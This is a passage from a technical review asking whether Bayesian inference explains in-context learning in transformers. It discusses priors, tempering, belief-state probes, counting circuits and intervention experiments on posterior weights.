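Here α depends on how well each example distinguishes the right task from its closest alternative, β combines the fixed penalties, including the one from the instruction, and ε is the distance between the real model and the idealised one.

Suppose the odd instruction favours "undo" by 1,000 to 1, the tasks have equal priors, and each example favours "reply" by 4 to 1. After five examples the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "reply". Repeating the same odd instruction with every example makes no difference, because the copies aren't independent evidence. If every example came with a different odd instruction, however, each instruction could add its own evidence for "undo". If each favoured "undo" by 5 to 1, more examples would make "undo", the wrong task, more likely.

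This result assumes, as is stated in the paper's appendix, that the architecture supplies the finite value, which pretraining data can't identify. The appendix also includes a counterexample showing that smoothness isn't enough. A smooth function can be zero at every supported instruction and arbitrarily large at the new one, so adding it to a predictor can change the new forecast by any amount without changing the supported ones. The theorem therefore shows that if the architecture turns an impossible instruction into a merely unlikely one, and the model stays near the idealised predictor, enough examples will outweigh it. It doesn't derive the model's behaviour from the pretraining mixture.

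In a controlled experiment, researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, with known priors and likelihoods. They moved the instruction's vector away from a familiar one and recorded the largest difference between the transformer's probabilities and those of the idealised predictor, averaged over five training runs.

| Distance moved, relative to the typical spacing of known instructions | Difference after 1 example | Difference after 64 examples |
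|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

The idealised predictor roughly approximates the transformer's probabilities for instructions close to known ones. When an instruction was at least as far from the known ones as they typically are from each other, the two could differ by about half, and more examples did not make them converge. The theorem's last term is therefore too large to ignore for really new instructions.

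The researchers also gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition written with the wrong symbol. When every example used ×, each added example changed the probabilities of the correct digits a lot at first and little later on. When the symbol varied between ×, / and −, large jumps continued even after many examples. This fits the distinction between shared and varying instructions. But nobody knows which uses of × occurred in the pretraining text, and the paper doesn't claim that using × for addition had probability zero.

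A task missing from pretraining is a harder problem for the Bayesian account than a missing instruction, because a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any number of examples. The paper proposes breaking the task into steps that the model learned in pretraining, so that it only has to identify a familiar task at each step. The error for the whole task is at most the sum of the errors for the steps.

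To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition, then gave it seven-digit addition as a new task. The model's probabilities were steadier from step to step when it followed a plan made of operations it had practised than when the plan itself required seven-digit additions. The second kind of plan did worse than answering directly. The researchers supplied both plans. Bayesian inference over known tasks may describe how the model carries out each step, but it doesn't explain how a model would find the steps for itself, which a full account of compositional generalization would need to explain.

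### A wider prior

A defender can reply that the model's prior covers more than the training tasks. Suppose a forecaster considers a fair coin as well as the two biased ones, but gives it a prior of only one in a million. A balanced sequence of about 235 flips would make the fair coin as probable as the two biased coins together, and after that her forecasts would settle near 1/2. Similarly, a model that gave some prior probability to strings with equal numbers of a's and b's in any order would have a well-defined posterior after "abaa", and would balance the letters.

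Low training loss is compatible with such a prior, because setting aside a millionth of the prior for other tasks adds at most 0.0000014 bits to the loss on an entire sequence. For the same reason, low loss is no evidence for such a prior, since the spare probability could go to almost anything. Suppose a forecaster gives a prior of one in a thousand to a process that always produces exactly 50 heads in its first 100 flips and then only tails. This adds at most 0.0014 bits per sequence to her loss, but after 100 flips with 50 heads she forecasts tails with probability 0.91. Someone who may choose the extra tasks after seeing the model's answers can explain a forecast of 0.91 as easily as one of 1/2.

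A wider prior explains a result only if we have independent reason to expect that prior. One good reason is that the researchers chose the prior in advance and generated the training data from it, as Cannella and colleagues did. The two-coin network was not trained on data generated from a wider prior.

Another possible source is the preference for simple predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues describe. Their generalizing predictor would handle a fair coin well, but their equation favours it when there are many training tasks, because memorizing many tasks requires a more complex predictor. Memorizing two coins requires very little complexity, so the equation should give the generalizing predictor almost no weight after long training. If transformers trained on only two coins still resist collapse, this particular wider prior is probably not the reason.

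For the strings of a's and b's, the wider prior would have to come from the architecture and the training process, since the data contain a single language. That may be a useful way to describe inductive biases, but it changes the claim, because the Bayesian account was supposed to explain in-context learning by the structure of the pretraining data. If equal numbers of a's and b's in any order were the only alternative with a positive prior, the forecaster would balance the letters every time. Getting 43.7% requires further alternatives, with weights that someone would have to estimate from other prompts.

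### Tempered posteriors

Tempering changes how much the evidence counts. It raises the likelihood to a power τ before combining it with the prior:

$$P_\tau(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi(\text{task})\, P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})^{\tau}$$

Ordinary Bayesian inference has τ = 1, and a smaller τ makes the posterior collapse more slowly. For the two coins, the odds become 2^(τd). With τ = 0.1, the average excess loss after 100 flips of a fair coin drops from 0.066 bits to 0.008.

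But a fixed τ only postpones the collapse, because d keeps growing. After 10,000 flips the excess loss is back to 0.066 bits. Tempering also does worse on the coins from training. After 20 heads and 10 tails, the ordinary forecast is 0.666, while the tempered one is only 0.556. If the coin is the heads-heavy one, tempering adds 0.037 bits to the expected loss on the next flip. A network that tempered all its inferences this strongly would have a noticeably higher training loss. To fit both kinds of sequence, τ would have to be close to 1 for familiar prompts and small for strange ones, and a defender would need a rule for setting it.

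Experience with tempering in other settings doesn't restrict τ to values below 1. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, which concerns Bayesian neural networks, reports that the coldest temperature is often best for accuracy. A cold posterior has τ above 1, so it collapses faster than an ordinary posterior. If τ may be above or below 1 depending on the data, a tempered account can fit both premature and delayed collapse.

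Tempering doesn't help when a prompt has probability zero, because zero to any positive power is still zero. Setting τ to 0 would avoid the problem only by ignoring the prompt. Tempering over the training tasks therefore cannot explain the compositional generalization that Ujváry and colleagues report, even if it explains the slower collapse.

In one case the architecture does fix τ in advance. Cannella and colleagues consider transformers that have no position information and respond only to the proportions of different items in the prompt. If such a network was trained on sequences of length n, it treats a sequence of length m as though it contained n observations. Its predictions then match those of a tempered posterior with τ = n/m.

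This gives a testable prediction for the coins. Suppose a network of this type learned the two-coin posterior from sequences of 100 flips. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, its forecast probability of heads should be between 0.44 and 0.56 about two-thirds of the time, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's would almost always be close to 1/3 or 2/3. The prediction doesn't apply to language models, which do use position information, and nobody has derived a value of τ for them.

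## Whether a Bayesian description constrains the circuits

A network's architecture can determine its forecasts on unusual prompts, as it does for transformers without position information. Inferring a network's internal workings from its forecasts is less direct. If a model's outputs match the posterior predictive of a known mixture on every prompt, we can infer something about what the network must store, but much less about how it computes its forecasts.

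### What a network has to remember

If two prompts call for different forecasts, either of the next token or of later ones, a network that makes those forecasts must be in a different state after each prompt, because the same state followed by the same tokens always gives the same outputs. For example, a forecaster who considers every coin bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before any flips and after heads, tails. If the next flip is heads, her forecast rises to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second, so a network that matches her must be in different states after the two prompts. A network that matches the two-coin forecaster can be in the same state after both, because for that forecaster a head and a tail cancel exactly.

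The network's state therefore has to be a sufficient statistic. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) gives the condition for the next token, where s is the summary that the network keeps of the prompt:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_1, \dots, x_n))$$

A recurrent network such as an LSTM retains information about the prompt only in its state, so the argument sets a lower bound on its memory. After 1,000 flips, heads minus tails can take 1,001 values, and each gives a different two-coin forecast. An exact match therefore requires 1,001 states, or about 10 bits. An approximate match requires far less memory. A counter that stops at +10 and −10 has 21 states, and its long-run loss on flips of either coin is only about 0.0002 bits per flip above the minimum possible.

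The argument is weaker for a transformer, because attention can access every earlier token. The activations at the last position have to determine the next forecast, but the network can recompute anything else later.

A sufficient statistic can also contain much more than the forecasts require. The whole prompt, for example, is a sufficient statistic. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on 14 prediction and bandit tasks with known Bayesian solutions, and the networks behaved almost exactly like those solutions. The researchers then tried to translate each network's states into the Bayesian solution's states, and vice versa. Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones preserved the outputs well, but translating in the other direction often didn't. The researchers suspect that the LSTM uses different states for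 the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which a Bayesian predictor treats as the same.

The argument doesn't use a prior or a posterior, and it applies to any accurate predictor, including the Pólya urn, whose balls record the counts. It is a good argument about what information a network must hold, but it doesn't establish whether the network computes posterior weights.

### Belief states in the residual stream

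Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this information in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. Even someone who knows such a model has to work out which hidden state it is in. Her belief state η is the posterior over the hidden states, written as a row of probabilities. When she sees token x, it becomes

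$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x and moving from each hidden state to each other one, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers in the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The predictions reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

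Accurate outputs largely guarantee this result. For Mess3, Shai and colleagues found that distances between next-token predictions closely track distances between belief states. The final layer has to contain the prediction, so it more or less has to contain the belief state too.

Their other process is a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. No single layer represented these belief states well, but all the layers together did. Distances in the combined representation matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. So the network kept information that it didn't need to forecast the next token. The sufficient-statistic argument implies that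 a recurrent network would have to do this, but Shai and colleagues had only hypothesized that transformers would too.

A transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand solves the same task perfectly, yet its activations don't represent the belief states linearly. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a linear representation, and finding one in trained networks is an empirical result. But Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their networks use this representation to update beliefs.

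### Heads that count

Researchers know more about the steps transformers use for Markov chains. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) studies transformers that have to learn a new chain's transition probabilities from each prompt. The transformers develop a counting version of the induction heads that some researchers treat as a rival to the Bayesian account.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the circuit. A first attention layer labels every token with the one before it. A second layer finds the positions whose label matches the current token and averages the tokens there. In the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, A, the tokens that followed A are B, C and B, so the second layer's output is two-thirds B and one-third C. A feed-forward layer can then turn these proportions into a prediction of the next token.

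A Bayesian who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely adds one to each count before calculating the proportions. If there are three possible tokens, and A has been followed twice by B and once by C, she gives B a probability of 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. If A had been followed 200 times by B and 100 times by C, the second layer's output would be the same, but her forecast for B would be 0.663. To match her forecasts, the network must also keep some record of how many cases it has seen, so the Bayesian description does constrain the circuit in this respect.

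A Bayesian description doesn't require the circuit to compute posterior weights, however. The circuit can count and apply a formula without comparing different sets of transition probabilities. Feder and Urbanke suggest that transformers do this, with attention collecting the statistics and the feed-forward layers learning the formula that suits the prior.

The Bayesian description also doesn't specify how a network learns to match it. When the next token depended on the previous two, attention-only transformers with three heads per layer first learned to predict from single-token frequencies, then from pairs and finally from triples, with long plateaus in between. These models ended at the Bayesian optimum, but models with a single head never did better than predicting from pairs.

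### The same forecasts from different networks

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* compares architectures on tasks with known answers. In the matching task, each sequence reveals a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. In the hidden-state task, each sequence comes from a new five-state hidden Markov model, which the start of the prompt describes. In the recall task, the network sees pairs of cues and targets and must then give the target for a cue. Mamba is a recurrent design in which the input controls what the state keeps. The first two columns show the average error in the forecast's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty), in bits.

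| Architecture | Matching | Hidden states | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Not reported |

On the matching task, the transformer, Mamba and the LSTM are almost equally close to the Bayesian answer. Only the transformer has attention, so we can't tell from the outputs whether a network uses attention. Feder and Urbanke cite a similar result by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, in which transformers and LSTMs reached the loss of the same Bayesian mixture.

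The matching task also requires little inference. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, but the posterior predictive for a new input is uniform over the outputs that haven't appeared yet. A network that follows this rule matches the Bayesian predictions exactly without weighing any pairings.

The hidden-state task shows that a close match to Bayesian predictions can hide a difference in computation. The researchers trained a larger transformer on sequences of 20 observations, along with a variant that had no attention in its top two layers. Tested only at that length, both networks would have seemed Bayesian, with errors of 0.00008 bits for the full transformer and 0.0016 bits for the variant. At 50 observations, the errors were 0.029 and 1.79 bits, respectively.

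The paper proposes that transformers set up the hypotheses in the first layer, eliminate some of them in the middle layers and refine the probabilities at the end. As evidence, it reports that removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. But removing a layer would damage almost any network that relies on all its layers, whatever they compute. The paper explicitly claims less than this, since it defines Bayesian inference as a property of "the input-output function the transformer computes".

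### From decodable to used

Shai and colleagues' regression is a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an accurate probe doesn't show that the quantity matters, because the probe may be detecting something else that is correlated with it, and because later layers may never use the quantity. In an extreme case, Mikulik and colleagues found that on bandit tasks they could often translate the states of untrained LSTMs into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones. Their explanation is that an untrained network tends to give every history its own state, so a flexible enough probe can compute the Bayesian answer itself.

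An intervention changes a model's activations to measure the effect on its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments that deleted the information a probe had found. The probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the deletion affected the output. A good deletion removes all of the targeted information and leaves the rest intact, which is difficult.

A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model uses the activations it reads. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a probe identified a prompt's task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at a single position with those from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of 28 layers. Replacing them at every example's output worked up to 96% of the time in layer 8, though only 7 of 56 task pairs reached 50%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies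 image models that count objects, also found that some middle-layer activations affected the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

A network can also extract the right latent variable and then use it badly. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) forced transformers to compress the examples into a short vector before seeing the query. The vector captured the task's true parameters, but these networks predicted no better than ordinary transformers, and both did badly on regression queries from a wider range than in training. Results on those queries improved a lot when the researchers supplied the correct formula for turning parameters into predictions.

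The clearest intervention on a Bayesian quantity in a language model had a largely negative result. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, gave several models labelled words and found a direction in the activations of most of them that tracked the uncertainty of a Bayesian who saw the same labels. They then removed this direction from one layer or from five in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The activations no longer tracked uncertainty along that direction, but the removal did no more specific damage to the model's Bayesian-like behaviour than removing random directions did. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty rather than a bottleneck. The model may store the same information elsewhere, or it may not use posterior uncertainty at all.

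### What would show that posterior weights drive the output

A convincing experiment would set the weights to values the prompt doesn't support and obtain the forecast those weights imply. If the network uses the weights as a belief, the same intervention should also change every other forecast that depends on it.

Mohammadpour and Franke tested this second requirement in their networks, which learn about a cause and its two effects. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, then raising the probability that the cause is "plus" from 0.8 to 0.9 should raise the probability that the unseen effect is "plus" from 0.68 to 0.74. They pushed the activations along the direction that seemed to carry the belief, and the forecasts for the cause and the unseen effect moved together roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because if a network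 stored the two forecasts separately, there would be no reason to expect one push to move both correctly.

These networks still departed from the textbook calculation by averaging the signals from the two effects instead of adding their log odds. Two agreeing effects therefore gave about the same signal as one. The normalisation layer then had to amplify the result according to how many effects had appeared, but the amplification was too weak for combinations held out of training. No one could have inferred from the posterior predictive that a normalisation layer would adjust for the number of effects.

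Yan and colleagues turned the idea of posterior weights into four properties that a network may or may not have:

1. In a long prompt, the hidden state depends only on the task and the latest token.
2. The task and the latest token make separate contributions, which add up.
3. In a shorter prompt, the task's contribution is a weighted average of the task vectors.
4. The weights in this average equal the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

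If all four hold, the hidden state after t tokens is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})\,\theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{latest token}}$$

where μ is the overall average, θ a task vector and ν the contribution of the latest token. In transformers trained on three dice, three Markov chains or three regressions, the properties mostly held in the middle layers.

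In the experiment with dice, replacing the weights moved the forecast. But a network that stored only the forecast, and no belief about the dice, could respond in the same way, because a forecast for the next roll is itself a weighted average of the three dice's probabilities.

The Markov chains are a better test because the same belief about the chain implies different forecasts after different tokens. In the early and middle layers, the task's contribution hardly depended on the latest token, so the network seemed to represent the chain separately from the forecast. When the researchers set the weights on the task vectors to random values, the divergence between the outputs and the forecast implied by those weights fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they attached the weights to the wrong task vectors, it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. In the last layers, the contributions of the task and the latest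 token no longer simply added together, as expected if the network was turning its belief into a forecast of what follows the current token.

Even this doesn't show how the network computes the weights. The network that counts heads minus tails and looks up the answer would pass the same kind of test, because changing its stored difference has the same effect as changing the posterior odds.

### New tasks and bracket strings

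Yan and colleagues also trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. Networks trained on enough rare tasks could handle new tasks, using a different part of their activations. The team suppressed either the space spanned by the common tasks' vectors or a second, nearly perpendicular space found by optimisation on rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each suppression removed. A figure above 100% means the loss rose by more than the context had lowered it.

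| Source | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Second space suppressed: common tasks | Second space suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The two spaces being nearly perpendicular means little, because random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. The selective damage is more informative, because it shows that the network depends on weights over known tasks when the task is familiar, and on a space that encodes statistics of the prompt, such as how often each number has come up, when the task is new. A Bayesian with a very broad prior would need only those statistics, so a single network's outputs can look Bayesian in both cases even though it uses quite different representations.

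The network trained on hidden bracket strings lacked even the first property. If all the strings are equally likely, the chance that the next bracket closes depends only on how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open. These two counts are a compact sufficient statistic, but the network, like the LSTMs, kept far more information than its forecasts required. The number of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, while the full history of brackets left only about 3% unexplained.

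The evidence from language models is weaker. When Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. But nobody knows the true posterior here, and any model that could tell the personas apart would probably show a similar rise. Yan and colleagues call this evidence observational and leave interventions on language models to future work.

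### Whether the description guided the search

Defenders of the Bayesian description can point out that researchers used it to decide what to look for. Without the belief-update equation, hardly anyone would have searched a transformer's activations for a fractal. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, went further. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for attention processing earlier tokens in parallel, then used them to predict the attention patterns and embeddings of small transformers in detail. The modification is essential because the original equations are the same for a transformer as for an LSTM.

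Critics can reply that any accurate predictor would show the same correlates. This seems right about the Mess3 fractal and the weights on the three dice, which are both nearly recoverable from the outputs, but it isn't true in general. Goldstein's handmade transformer predicts perfectly without a linear representation of belief states, and the bracket network predicts almost perfectly without task vectors. So if we find a feature that an equally accurate network can lack, we learn something about the network that we couldn't infer from its accuracy.

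The Bayesian description has been a good source of hypotheses about circuits, but researchers had to test each one separately, and some failed. The description helped most when they combined it with facts about the architecture. On its own, it specifies which prompts a network must distinguish but rules out very few ways of distinguishing them.

Feder and Urbanke warn that agreement in loss is not enough, so they suggest comparing trained transformers with a design that learns which tokens to select, counts them exactly and then applies the known Bayesian formula. This resembles the test proposed for whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule. The comparison requires a source whose Bayesian formula is known, so for now it is possible only with synthetic data.
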